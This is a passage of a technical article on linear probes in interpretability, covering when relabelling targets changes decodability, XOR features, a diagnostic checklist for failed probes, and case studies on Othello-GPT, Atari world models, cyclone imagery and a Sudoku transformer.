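None of this explains why Li and colleagues' best linear probes scored about five points higher than Nanda and colleagues' on the same trained weights. The most likely reason is that the two groups trained or tested their probes differently.

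### Which relabellings can change the result

The derivation gives a general rule for predicting when a change of labels will matter. Suppose that a linear probe predicts a target y as w·x + k. If the new target is y′ = a y + b, where a and b are fixed numbers, then

y′ = (a w)·x + (a k + b)

This is another linear probe, and it fits exactly as well as the first. A relabelling of this form is called affine, and it never changes whether a linear probe can decode the target. The same holds when the target is a vector and a fixed invertible matrix replaces a. Renaming classes is a special case, because it only reorders the rows of the probe's matrix.

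The rule no longer applies when the multiplier depends on the input. To turn absolute colour into player-relative colour, we multiply by s, so the new probe would need weights w on Black's turns and −w on White's, but a linear probe uses the same weights for every input.

| Change of target | Formula | Can it change linear decodability? |
|---|---|---|
| Code white as 0 instead of −1 | (c + 1) / 2 | No |
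| Swap the names "black" and "white" | −c | No |
| Give a person's age instead of their year of birth | current year − year of birth | Not if both years are linearly decodable |
| Label discs mine or theirs instead of black or white | s × c | Yes |
| Count chess rows from the mover's side instead of White's | 4.5 + t × (row − 4.5), where t is +1 for White to move and −1 for Black | Yes |

The age example also depends on context, since the current year varies between texts. A linear probe still works there because the context variable is added, and the probe can add two readings. The probe can fail when the context variable multiplies the target. A fixed nonlinear conversion, such as taking a logarithm, can also change the result.

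A context variable has no effect if it never varies in the data, so a study that samples only positions with Black to move will get the same score with either set of labels.

Conversely, since m = c × s, a network that encoded absolute colour and the player to move as separate directions would look linear with black/white labels and nonlinear with mine/theirs labels. The derivation doesn't favour player-relative labels, so researchers have to measure which encoding a trained network uses.

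### When the network also writes the XOR

So far the network has written only m and s. Nothing prevents it from computing their product as well and writing that along a third direction, w:

x = m v + s u + (m × s) w + noise

The average activation is now w for black discs and −w for white ones. Because the averages differ, a linear probe can do better than a constant guess, by an amount that depends on how large w is compared with the noise. A linear probe can therefore read both sets of labels from a network of this kind.

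Language models often seem to represent XORs of features, even for combinations with no obvious use. In the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to refute a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that such XORs are common. Marks took short statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop ending each statement.

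Marks trained a probe to predict the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not". He chose this combination because he could think of no reason for a model to compute it, yet the probe was almost perfectly accurate. He also subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the unnegated statements. By the equal-means theorem, a linear probe then cannot recover "contains not", but probes could still recover the XOR. When he shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe no longer beat the 75% accuracy that comes from predicting the OR of the two features instead. This suggests that the XOR direction came from training and not from the model's architecture alone.

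The replies to the post weakened the result but did not overturn it. One commenter ran a similar test on a different model, using the sentiment of Amazon reviews in place of negation. The probes for the two separate features scored above 90%, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. Another reported that accuracy on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only at the last layer. Others asked how some of Marks's probes could score well below 50%. He traced this to his dataset, which had 1,500 statements of each kind for a model with 5,120 activation dimensions. When a small, balanced dataset is split, a chance pattern in the training part is reversed in the test part, so a probe that learns the pattern tends to get the test examples wrong. He reran the experiment with 10,000 inputs as a check. He added that a proper test would need features that don't depend on single words.

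The commenters also disagreed about why the XORs appear. One suggested that they are a side effect. If the model consistently represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present, a probe can use the difference to recover the XOR. Another thought that early layers might compute many combinations in case later layers need them.

If networks have XOR directions, it is also unclear why linear probes ever carry over to new data. Suppose we train a probe for feature a on examples where feature b is always false. In these examples a and "a XOR b" are identical, so the probe may rely on both directions. If the two are equally strong, the probe falls to chance when b is true, because "a XOR b" is then the opposite of a. Marks noted that real probes usually do better than this. He favoured the explanation that activations vary more along the directions for simple features than along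 those for XORs. His plots of the activations partly supported this, but he had no good explanation for why the variation would differ.

Later work on small networks suggests one. Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a single layer can make the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, even when the features share dimensions. This is enough for XOR, because with features coded as 0 or 1

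a XOR b = a + b − 2 (a AND b)

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of this kind. The main setting had 100 inputs, three active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. Each neuron's weight on each input took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in a pattern that looked random. The neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights on any two inputs a and b. Ignoring the other inputs, the groups respond as follows.

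| a | b | N₁ (0.1 and 0.1) | N₂ (0.1 and −0.25) | N₃ (−0.25 and 0.1) | N₄ (−0.25 and −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Newgas trained the layer only on AND, which is 4 × (N₁ + N₄ − N₂ − N₃), but the four columns can be combined to give any function of a and b. From the table, the weights for XOR and for a alone are

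a XOR b = 6.67 N₂ + 6.67 N₃ − 13.33 N₄

a = 4 N₁ + 2.67 N₂ − 4 N₃ − 2.67 N₄

The XOR weights are more than twice as large, with a length of 16.3 compared with 6.8. This difference could explain why linear probes often carry over to new data. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so when a and "a XOR b" fit the training data equally well, the probe should rely mostly on a. On this account, XORs become readable as a side effect of one dense layer computing many things at once, and simple features remain easier to read.

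The explanation depends on few inputs being active at once. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, Newgas's network began to replace AND with cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs. This may partly explain why Othello-GPT doesn't expose absolute colour as a side effect, since on average more than half the squares hold a disc and the player to move is relevant to all of them. Nobody seems to have tested this link directly.

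A network can also encode an XOR linearly because its task requires one. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of bits that changes by a fixed rule, in which each new bit is the XOR of three old ones. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbouring bits but predicted the XOR at chance, and after the second layer their accuracy on the XOR was 98.4%. Othello-GPT doesn't need absolute colour in the same way, because the player-relative board already determines the legal moves.

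## What to check when a linear probe fails

The exclusive-or explains why linear probes failed on Othello-GPT, but researchers worked this out after they knew the answer. Someone who gets a low probe score on a new network doesn't have that knowledge. A badly chosen target variable is one of several possible causes, and a few more measurements can usually narrow them down. Most of these measurements only need extra probes on activations already saved.

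### Why a linear probe can score badly

The activations may lack information about the target variable. The network may never have computed the target, or may have discarded it before the probed layer. Sometimes the input never contained the information.

The activations may also encode the same facts linearly under different labels, as with "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white" in Othello. Or they may encode the target only nonlinearly, for example as a position along a curve, in which case changing the labels will not make the encoding linear.

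A linear probe may instead fail because it had too little training data or a badly chosen penalty on large weights, or because the researcher read the wrong layer or token. Some positions in a sequence are also unusual. Nanda noticed that Othello-GPT's residual stream vector is about 20 times as long at the first move as at any other, and partly for this reason he left the opening moves out of his probe's training data. Li and colleagues found that moderately sized nonlinear probes decoded a square best when it had been in its current state for some time, but not for too long.

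*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that a small or diluted sample can make a probe's score badly misleading. Hai and Li probed language models for demographic information such as gender and scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On matched pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", a probe scores 1.0. In their opening example, the same probe on the same network falls to 0.70 on a corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and to 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer such mentions.

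Hai and Li derive the best possible AUC when a fraction α of the inputs carries the signal. If the classes are perfectly separable, their formula reduces to α² + 2α(1 − α) + (1 − α)²/2, which is 0.755 at α = 0.3. No probe can do better, linear or not. They also estimate the smallest fraction that a test on n examples can detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it comes to about

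α* = 5.1 / (s√n)

where s is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. If s is 1 and there are 1,000 examples, about 16% of the inputs must carry the signal. Below that fraction, Hai and Li recommend reporting the test as "underpowered" and drawing no conclusion about the network.

The last explanation is interference. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the directions are random, k features of equal strength in d dimensions add noise of about √(k/d) when a probe reads another feature of strength 1. With 512 dimensions, 30 other features add noise of 0.24, so a probe that reads along the feature's own direction with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong about 2% of the time. With 120 other features, the noise is 0.48 and the error rate is about 15%. A fitted probe can do somewhat better,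 as in the example of "cat" and "happy".

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough to read features from a typical input, where m is the total number of features. A guarantee for the worst case requires quadratic growth. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) accordingly distinguishes superposed features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear one. So a network can write every feature as a direction and still defeat a linear probe, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) also point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*

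### The diagnostic table

The table lists the checks roughly in the order in which they are worth running.

| Check | Result that points to another target variable | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the probe at other layers and tokens, with more data and a range of weight penalties | The score stays low | The score rises: the original probe was badly trained or in the wrong place |
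| Probe for something the activations must contain, such as the latest token | The probe succeeds | The probe fails: suspect a fault in the code or data |
| Train a nonlinear probe on the same activations | It scores far above the linear probe | It stays near the floor: the information is probably missing |
| Train a nonlinear probe on an untrained copy of the network | It stays near the floor | It matches the score on the trained network: the probe is computing the target from the input |
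| Count which classes the linear probe confuses | It mixes up particular classes and gets the rest right | Errors affect all classes and grow with the number of features present: interference |
| Fit a separate linear probe for each value of a suspected context variable | Each does about as well as the nonlinear probe | No gain: the context variable is wrong, or the code is nonlinear |
| Apply the probe from one context to the other with its output flipped | It still works | It fails: the network uses different directions in the two contexts |
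| Probe for the context variable itself | A linear probe finds it | No probe finds it: a nonlinear probe for the original target should then fail too |
| Find the inputs that activate the nonlinear probe's hidden units | Each unit responds in only one context, to one value of a simpler variable | Units respond to successive ranges of one quantity in every context: a nonlinear code |

A large gap between the linear and nonlinear probes shows that the activations contain the information but a linear probe can't extract it under these labels. Both a poor choice of labels and a truly nonlinear code produce such a gap, so the gap alone doesn't show which one is present.

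A nonlinear probe can stay at the floor even when the network linearly encodes a related variable. If a version of Othello-GPT stored whether each disc was mine or theirs but not whose turn it was, no probe of any size could recover black and white from its activations, because a disc's color depends on both facts. A linear probe for mine and theirs would still work perfectly. Splitting the data by whose turn it is would catch this case, because the researcher supplies the missing fact.

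A probe's score, even a poor one, should be compared with a probe's score on an untrained network, because random weights can preserve much of the information in the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that linear probes can read broad families of functions of the input from randomly initialised networks. Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulation that passed two hidden coordinates through a fixed random transformation and then an untrained two-layer network. A linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

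### Splitting the data by context

To test a suspected context variable G, a researcher divides the examples by its value and fits a separate linear probe to each group:

p_g(x) = softmax(W_g x), trained only on examples where G = g

When a researcher suspects that some fact affects the encoding, they can split the data by that fact, train a linear probe on each part, and compare the combined accuracy on held-out data with that of a single linear probe trained on everything. In Othello, this fact is which player is about to move. The labels don't change, so the method is convenient early on, when the researcher doesn't yet know what the new labels should be. Nanda split the data because rewriting the labels seemed like more work, and he later wrote that a single probe with flipped labels would have been cleaner.

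A split needs its own controls because it gives the probe extra information. If someone split Othello positions by whether the disc on D4 was black, every position in the black group would have the same answer for D4, and that group's probe would predict D4 perfectly on any network, including an untrained one. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. For example, splitting by stage of the game separates mostly empty boards from nearly full ones, and a constant guess does better on each group than on the mixture. The researcher should recompute the accuracy of a constant guess within each group and run the same split on an untrained network. The split is informative only if it improves accuracy much more on the trained network.

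If the separate probes succeed, the next step is to apply one group's probe to the other group's examples. In Othello, a probe trained on Black's turns should classify the empty squares correctly on White's turns but get nearly every disc wrong. With an average of 30 empty squares out of 64, its accuracy would be about 47%, well below the 73% for a probe that identifies the empty squares and guesses the colours. A score so far below guessing means the probe has found the right direction with the wrong sign, so swapping its "black" and "white" outputs should bring its accuracy close to that of a probe trained on White's turns. If the score is near 73% with or without the swap, the two groups use unrelated directions, and no simple relabelling will make one probe work for both.

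A successful swap also identifies the new label. The activations linearly encode the variable that stays constant when the output flips with the context.

### Othello-GPT as if the answer were unknown

Suppose a researcher knows only that a linear probe gets at least 20.4% of squares wrong when classifying them as black, white or empty.

**Layer and training.** Li and colleagues probed after every layer, and the linear error stayed between 20.4% and 23.1%, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the failure. Too little training data is also an unlikely cause. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for their linear probes, which converged after about 100,000 training samples and still scored poorly with these labels.

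Li and colleagues (2022) found that a nonlinear probe's error falls to 1.7% after the seventh layer, which means the network's activations contain the state of the Othello board. The same kind of probe stays near 26% error on an untrained network, so the probe isn't computing the board from the list of moves by itself.

**The confused classes.** The relabelling would first have shown up in which classes the probe confused. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy as early as the first layer, after its attention heads have run, so the errors must be almost entirely about colour. They measured a board-wide error of 25%. Since an average of 34 squares hold a disc, the probe gets the colour of about 47% of the discs wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues considered only the three-way probe because occupancy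 was easy to read, but that probe's overall error rate hides the difference between empty squares, which it classifies almost perfectly, and the two colours, which it can hardly tell apart.

This pattern is also evidence against interference, because overlapping features should make it harder to read empty squares as well as colours. The network has enough dimensions to represent the board, since Nanda estimated that this takes two directions per square, or 128 of the 512 dimensions.

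**The split by turn.** If a linear probe fails only on the colours, something might be reversing them. In a game where players alternate, an obvious candidate is whose turn it is, and testing this takes only two more linear probes, one for each player's turns. Nanda's pair passed both this test and the swapped-output test, so a researcher can discover the relabelling at this step.

**The context variable.** A probe for whose turn it is should succeed easily, because the first layer's input includes a learned vector for the position in the sequence. Nanda suggested averaging this vector over even positions and subtracting the average over odd ones to get an "I am playing white" direction. The network therefore encodes both facts the nonlinear probe would need to compute a disc's colour, namely whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move.

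If the nonlinear probe multiplies these two facts using a pair of hidden units per square, sorting the positions by whose turn it is would show units that are inactive on every second move. Nanda's main idea at the start of his project was to analyze one of the trained nonlinear probes, but he thought it would be tedious and studied the network's own neurons instead.

The colour errors and the split by turn would have been enough, and neither requires understanding how the network works internally. The remaining checks strengthen the explanation.

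### Breakout and Pong: scores that nearly agree

In Othello-GPT, the gap between the best linear and nonlinear probes was nearly 19 percentage points. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, reports a much smaller gap in two learned simulators, networks trained to predict how a video game will respond to the player. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and passes them to a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise from an image, using a network that narrows to a bottleneck and widens again.

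Zhang recorded 10,000 frames from each of the Atari games Breakout and Pong and read the objects' true positions from the console's memory. The scores are R², the share of a target's variance that a probe accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average. The table gives the best layer's score for Breakout.

| Target | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear | Raw pixels |
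|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.48 |
| Paddle | 0.9994 | 0.9987 | 1.0000 | 0.9994 | 0.9989 |
| Score | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

Both networks do even better in Pong, where linear probes score 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball and nonlinear probes score 0.995 and 0.99. Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear. Adding a hidden layer to the probe can improve these scores only slightly, so there is little reason to look for new labels for these targets.

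In the table, the paddle and the game score are almost perfectly readable from the raw pixels, so decoding them accurately from the activations is no evidence that the network computed anything. For the ball's horizontal position, adding a hidden layer to the probe reduces the unexplained variance from 0.15 to 0.09 in IRIS and from 0.19 to 0.09 in DIAMOND. The 0.10 gap in DIAMOND is small next to Othello's, but it is about half of what the linear probe missed. For the ball's vertical position, both probes do badly, and by nearly the same amount. If the network stored the information and the linear probe only needed a better label, the nonlinear probe should have done better than the linear one, so the information is more likely missing.

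The choice of layer could have reversed the conclusion. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 on Breakout, and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. Zhang attributes this to connections that bypass the bottleneck and mix information nonlinearly, but the negative score suggests overfitting. A linear probe can score about 0 by setting its weights to zero and always predicting the average, so one that scores well below 0 on held-out frames has fitted noise in its training data. Zhang used the same weight penalty throughout. A stronger penalty should at least bring the score up to 0, and might show that some of the information is linear. The untrained network scored about −1.2 on every target, probably for the same reason, so 0 is a more sensible floor than the untrained network's score.

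### TC-Bench: stronger probes that don't help

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) describe a case with the opposite diagnosis in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*. They built TC-Bench, a dataset of infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones with the air pressure at each storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained linear probes to read this pressure from existing vision models without changing the models' weights. The probes did clearly worse on intense storms, defined as those with a central pressure below 980 hPa.

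Their setup avoids some common training faults. They balanced moderate and intense storms, kept all images of a storm in the same data split, and chose the weight penalty by cross-validation from 10⁻³ to 10⁶. They also repeated the test using an average over image regions instead of the model's summary token, and the errors still rose with storm intensity.

Next they tried stronger probes on DINOv3, the image model that had done best with a linear probe. The errors below are in standard deviations of pressure, so always guessing the average would score about 1. The table also includes three models trained on video.

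| Model and probe | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, two-layer probe | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| DINOv3, small transformer as probe | 0.284 | 0.503 |
| VideoMAE | 0.333 | 0.434 |
| V-JEPA2 | 0.235 | 0.334 |
| X-CLIP | 0.251 | 0.353 |

The transformer probe beat the two-layer probe by a wide margin on moderate storms but was slightly worse on intense ones. Extra capacity helps when the activations contain information in a form that is hard to read, and it didn't help on intense storms. Replacing pressure with its logarithm, or any other fixed function of pressure, therefore won't improve the score, because a nonlinear probe could learn that conversion itself. A new target could help only if the conversion relied on a fact missing from the activations.

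The images might have lacked the information, so Yao and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the pixels. Its mean error on intense storms was 0.4, lower than either DINOv3 probe in the table. This suggests that the images contain information about pressure and that DINOv3 loses some of it. DINOv3's activations for intense storms also lie closer together and vary in about 60% fewer effective dimensions, which supports this interpretation.

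The loss is only partial. An error of 0.5 is still half that of guessing the average. V-JEPA2 also has a lower error than the network trained on pixels, although V-JEPA2 takes several frames as input and Yao and colleagues may have scaled the two errors differently. They don't claim that nonlinear probes or task-specific training could never recover useful physical information from such models. Training a probe on intense storms alone would be a useful check, because a single probe has to fit both groups.

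*What Semantics Survive the Connector?* (2026) used a nonlinear probe in the same way to study video editing. It compared activations before and after a connector, the component that passes a vision-language model's output to a video generator. The nonlinear probes were more accurate than the linear ones overall, but their accuracy on the requested colour and material still fell after the connector. The connector had made some of the information harder to read linearly and had apparently removed some altogether.

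### What a negative result supports

A failed linear probe shows at most that one target is not linearly decodable at one layer, and only if the researcher has ruled out a poorly trained probe and too small a sample. The claim that the state is not linearly represented is much broader. It covers every way of labelling the state and every layer and token where the network might store it, and it concerns how the network encodes the state, not just what a probe can decode. One successful target would refute this claim, even after many others had failed.

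Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location in the network, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. They use Othello as one example of how much the feature's definition matters. To show that the dataset matters too, they cite GloVe, an early set of word vectors. The same arithmetic on these vectors correctly answered 75% of analogy questions on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

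A careful report of the 2022 result would name the model and data, the labels, the layers, the untrained baseline and the nonlinear probe's score. It might read: "In Othello-GPT trained on random games, linear probes for black, white and empty got at least 20.4% of squares wrong after every layer. Their lowest error on an untrained network was 26.7%, and a two-layer probe on the trained network reached 1.7%. The colours are therefore present in the activations but not linearly decodable under these labels." That report would have remained true after Nanda found labels that a linear probe could decode. Calling the encoding nonlinear requires positive evidence of its shape, because a researcher can't test every possible set of labels.

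## Where better target variables come from

Each extra target a researcher tries makes a chance success more likely, so it is better to start with a few well-motivated candidates. Most of the good ones so far have come from the rules of the task or from the network's own components. Newer methods use an optimiser to make part of the choice, but the researcher still has to make the rest.

### Symmetries of the task

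If we swap the colour of every disc on an Othello board and also give the turn to the other player, the legal moves stay exactly the same. Let L(b, p) be the set of legal moves on board b for player p, and let a bar mark the swapped version. Then

L(b̄, p̄) = L(b, p)

A network that predicts legal moves doesn't need to distinguish two positions that differ only in having the colors and the player to move swapped. Both positions have the same legal moves, and each move leads to another such pair, so the difference never matters later in the game. Player-relative labels, unlike absolute ones, describe both positions the same way. The player-relative board is thus the smallest description of the whole board that the task needs. It also halves the work of finding legal moves, since a pattern such as "their disc next to mine" would otherwise need separate detectors for Black and White.

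For other tasks, the researcher can likewise list changes to the world that leave the correct output unchanged, then look for labels that those changes don't affect. In Othello, the argument holds for any flipping rule that treats both players alike. Results from *MetaOthello* (2026) fit this. Its networks learned several variants of the game, including some with modified rules and one with scrambled move tokens, and linear probes could read mine, yours and empty in every variant.

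In chess, swapping the colours preserves the rules only if we also flip the board vertically, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. The flip also changes the legal moves, so e4 becomes e5. This symmetry suggests labelling pieces as "mine" or "theirs" and counting rows from the mover's side, but a network that counted rows this way would have to convert its answer back into ordinary square names.

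A symmetry shows which facts are unnecessary for predicting the moves, but not which facts the network stores. A network that also kept track of colours would predict the same moves. Even the facts that the symmetry leaves may not all be necessary. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had the right legal moves. From about the thirtieth move on, the network sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the probes had the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. A better target for those positions might be narrower than the board, such as whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it.

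### What the output depends on: Sudoku

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9 by 9 grid with some digits filled in as clues. The solver fills the other cells so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and 3 by 3 box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a list of clues followed by the steps of a solving program. Each combination of cell and digit has its own token, 729 in all, and other tokens mark where the clues end and where the program makes or undoes a guess. The network completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 unseen puzzles.

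Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the 576-dimensional residual stream at the end of the clues, using 5,120 puzzles, and tested them on another 1,280. They tried three targets in turn.

| Question for each probe | Number of probes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | peaks at about 80%, after layer 4 |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% in layers 4 to 6 |
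| Is this digit present in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% in the middle layers, and still there in the last |

In the lower two rows, a prediction counts as correct only if a whole group of answers is right, such as all nine digits for a cell. The probes for possible digits (candidates) got worse in the last layer.

The first target copied the square-by-square approach of the Othello work. Kniazev and Fijalkow took the second from the Othello relabelling, reasoning that a solver works more with what could go in a cell than with what is already there. They found the third by comparing the candidate probes they had trained for the second. Each digit has 81 of these probes, one per cell, each with a weight vector. The similarity between two cells' vectors depended on how many rows, columns or boxes the cells shared, whereas we'd expect the vectors to be roughly perpendicular if the network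 stored each cell's candidates separately.

We can predict the size of the effect by assuming that the vector for a cell is the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, one each for its row, column and box. Two cells that share one of these then have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and two cells that share two have 2/3. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The measurements at layer 6 are very close to these values.

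| The two cells share | Measured similarity | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a row and a box | 0.648 | 0.667 |
| a column and a box | 0.657 | 0.667 |
| only a row | 0.339 | 0.333 |
| only a column | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| only a box | 0.340 | 0.333 |
| none of these | −0.016 | 0 |

The 729 candidate directions looked like combinations of 243 simpler ones, which led to the third set of probes. The smaller set also fits into the network more easily, because 576 dimensions have room for 243 perpendicular directions but not 729.

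Candidates follow linearly from the row, column and box facts because of the rules. Write R, C and B for whether a digit is present in a cell's row, column and box, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when

R + C + B < ½

which is a single threshold on a sum, so a linear probe can apply it. (The paper's sentence on this point has "absent" where the rule requires "present".)

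The digit in a filled cell doesn't follow in the same way. As Kniazev and Fijalkow point out, a digit can be present in a cell's row, column and box while the cell itself is empty. Knowing which cells are filled doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a grid has 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, and 7s in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. If we swap these 5s and 7s, every row, column and box still contains the same digits and the same cells are filled, so no probe could use these facts to tell the two grids apart. The swap also leaves every candidate unchanged, so it's another symmetry of the task. The third target therefore isn't strictly a relabelling, because it drops information about the grid that the next step doesn't need.

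This may also explain why the first set of probes stopped near 80%. A filled cell's digit is always present in its row, column and box, so a linear probe can add up the three readings for each digit and choose the digit with the highest total. It goes wrong only when some other digit is also present in all three. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the expected score. Suppose that 25 of the 81 cells hold clues, so that any other cell is filled with probability 0.3. In half of cases, one cell can supply the other digit to both the box and either the row or the column, and otherwise it takes three separate cells. The chance that a given wrong digit is present in all three is then

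½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.059

With eight wrong digits and ties broken at random, the probe would be right on about 80% of filled cells. If Kniazev and Fijalkow scored only filled cells, their result can be explained without any cell-by-cell encoding.

To find out whether the network uses the row, column and box directions, they took 300 puzzles at the end of the clues, together with the next step of each, in which a cell received its digit. Call the activations x before the step and x₂ after it. For the digit and the three groups that contain the cell, they moved the readings along the probe directions w from one to the other:

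x′ = x + Σ (w·x₂ − w·x) w

The edited network should treat the digit as already placed and stop predicting it. Before the edit, the correct placement was the network's top prediction, with an average score of 16.8. Editing at layer 4 lowered that score by 24.8 and changed the top prediction in more than 99% of cases. At layers 3 and 4, about three quarters of the new top predictions were legal on the original grid, so the edit didn't simply scramble the network.

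The test has a weakness. Kniazev and Fijalkow say the row, column and box code appears at layer 4, but an edit at the earliest layer already lowered the score by 14 and changed the top prediction in 98.7% of cases. They took x₂ from a point where the placement was the latest token, so the early edits may have worked by carrying over a trace of that token. They acknowledge that their causal evidence comes from one kind of edit, and that they studied one network on one kind of puzzle.

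A good target can also appear to fail later in the sequence. When the same 243 probes were applied unchanged to later steps of the solution, their strict accuracy fell towards zero. Their directions still separated "present" from "absent" almost perfectly in layers 4 to 7, with an AUC of about 1. But the best threshold had shifted, because nearly every digit is present in nearly every row by the end.

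Finding targets this way requires writing down how the output depends on the state, which is easy for a puzzle and much harder for ordinary text.

### Neurons and attention heads that change with context

Examining a network's components sometimes reveals a useful label that the rules don't suggest. In Othello-GPT, the alternating colours of neuron 1393 and the attention heads that attended only to every second move were both evidence for a label that depends on whose turn it is. To test any neuron for this kind of dependence, a researcher can record its average activation for each label, separately for each value of a suspected context variable. If the label with the highest average activation changes with the context, a label defined relative to that context will probably describe the neuron better.

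Examining the Sudoku network's attention heads could have identified rows, columns and boxes as relevant without any probe. Kniazev and Fijalkow found heads in the middle layers that attended mostly to one box, or to a block of three rows or three columns. These heads lowered the scores of digits already present there. When they replaced the output of three such heads with its average, one head at a time, the scores of illegal placements in the head's own region rose by 0.94 to 1.69, while those in a comparison region fell slightly.

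Some neurons in the same network's last layer track another variable. For each cell, Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged every neuron's activation according to how many candidates the cell had left. They found 91 neurons that became active only when a particular cell was down to one candidate, and every cell had at least one such neuron. Each of these neurons raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about the same amount, and earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first. So the natural target for this layer is whether a cell has one candidate left, regardless of which digit it is.

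Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarise two further studies of Othello-GPT's neurons. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found an early-layer neuron that becomes active after a move traps a disc. The neuron then updates the network's representation of the board to show that disc flipped. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fits a decision tree to each neuron to describe its behaviour as a rule about the board. This automates the search for neurons that follow rules, but the trees can only combine the board features they are given. With black and white as the features, a tree for neuron 1393 would need a separate branch for each player's turn.

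### Extra variables

Some useful targets describe what has just happened rather than the current state. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the latest move had flipped the disc on each square. Few discs flip on any move, so the paper reports F1 scores, which are given here as percentages.

| Layer | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
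| Flipped or not | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

These values probably start one layer later than the headings suggest, like those for the player-relative board in the same paper.

They were surprised that the network encodes flips. A flip is the difference between one board and the next, so a program could track the game by applying flips one move at a time. An eight-layer transformer can't do that for 60 moves, so it must use the information in some other way.

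The flips are also closely tied to the player-relative labels. For a square that already held a disc, let m be +1 for mine and −1 for theirs, as seen by the player about to move, and let F be 1 if the latest move flipped the disc and 0 if it didn't. Then

m(now) = −m(before) − 2F

The sign changes because the turn passes to the other player, and a flip cancels that change. In the opening C4, the disc on D4 flips and stays "theirs", while the disc on E4 doesn't flip and goes from "mine" to "theirs". Because the relation is a sum, a linear probe that can read any two of these quantities can also read the third. A high F1 score therefore doesn't show that the network has a separate direction for flips, since the score could come from information about the current and previous boards.

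Nanda and colleagues also edited the activations, subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just turned over. The average number of errors in the predicted moves, compared with the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped, fell from 1.686 to 0.486. This effect was weaker than that of editing with the "mine" and "theirs" directions, which lowered the average from 2.723 to 0.10. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so the "flipped" direction may work partly because it overlaps with "theirs".

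More recently, Cao and colleagues tried the legality of the latest move as a target. They took 800 games and replaced one move in each test case with an illegal one, so the sequences differed in only one token. The illegal move was either onto an occupied square, onto an empty square where it traps nothing, or one that would have been legal for the other player. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy (chance is 50%). A probe that also classified the kind of violation reached 77.6% (chance is 25%).

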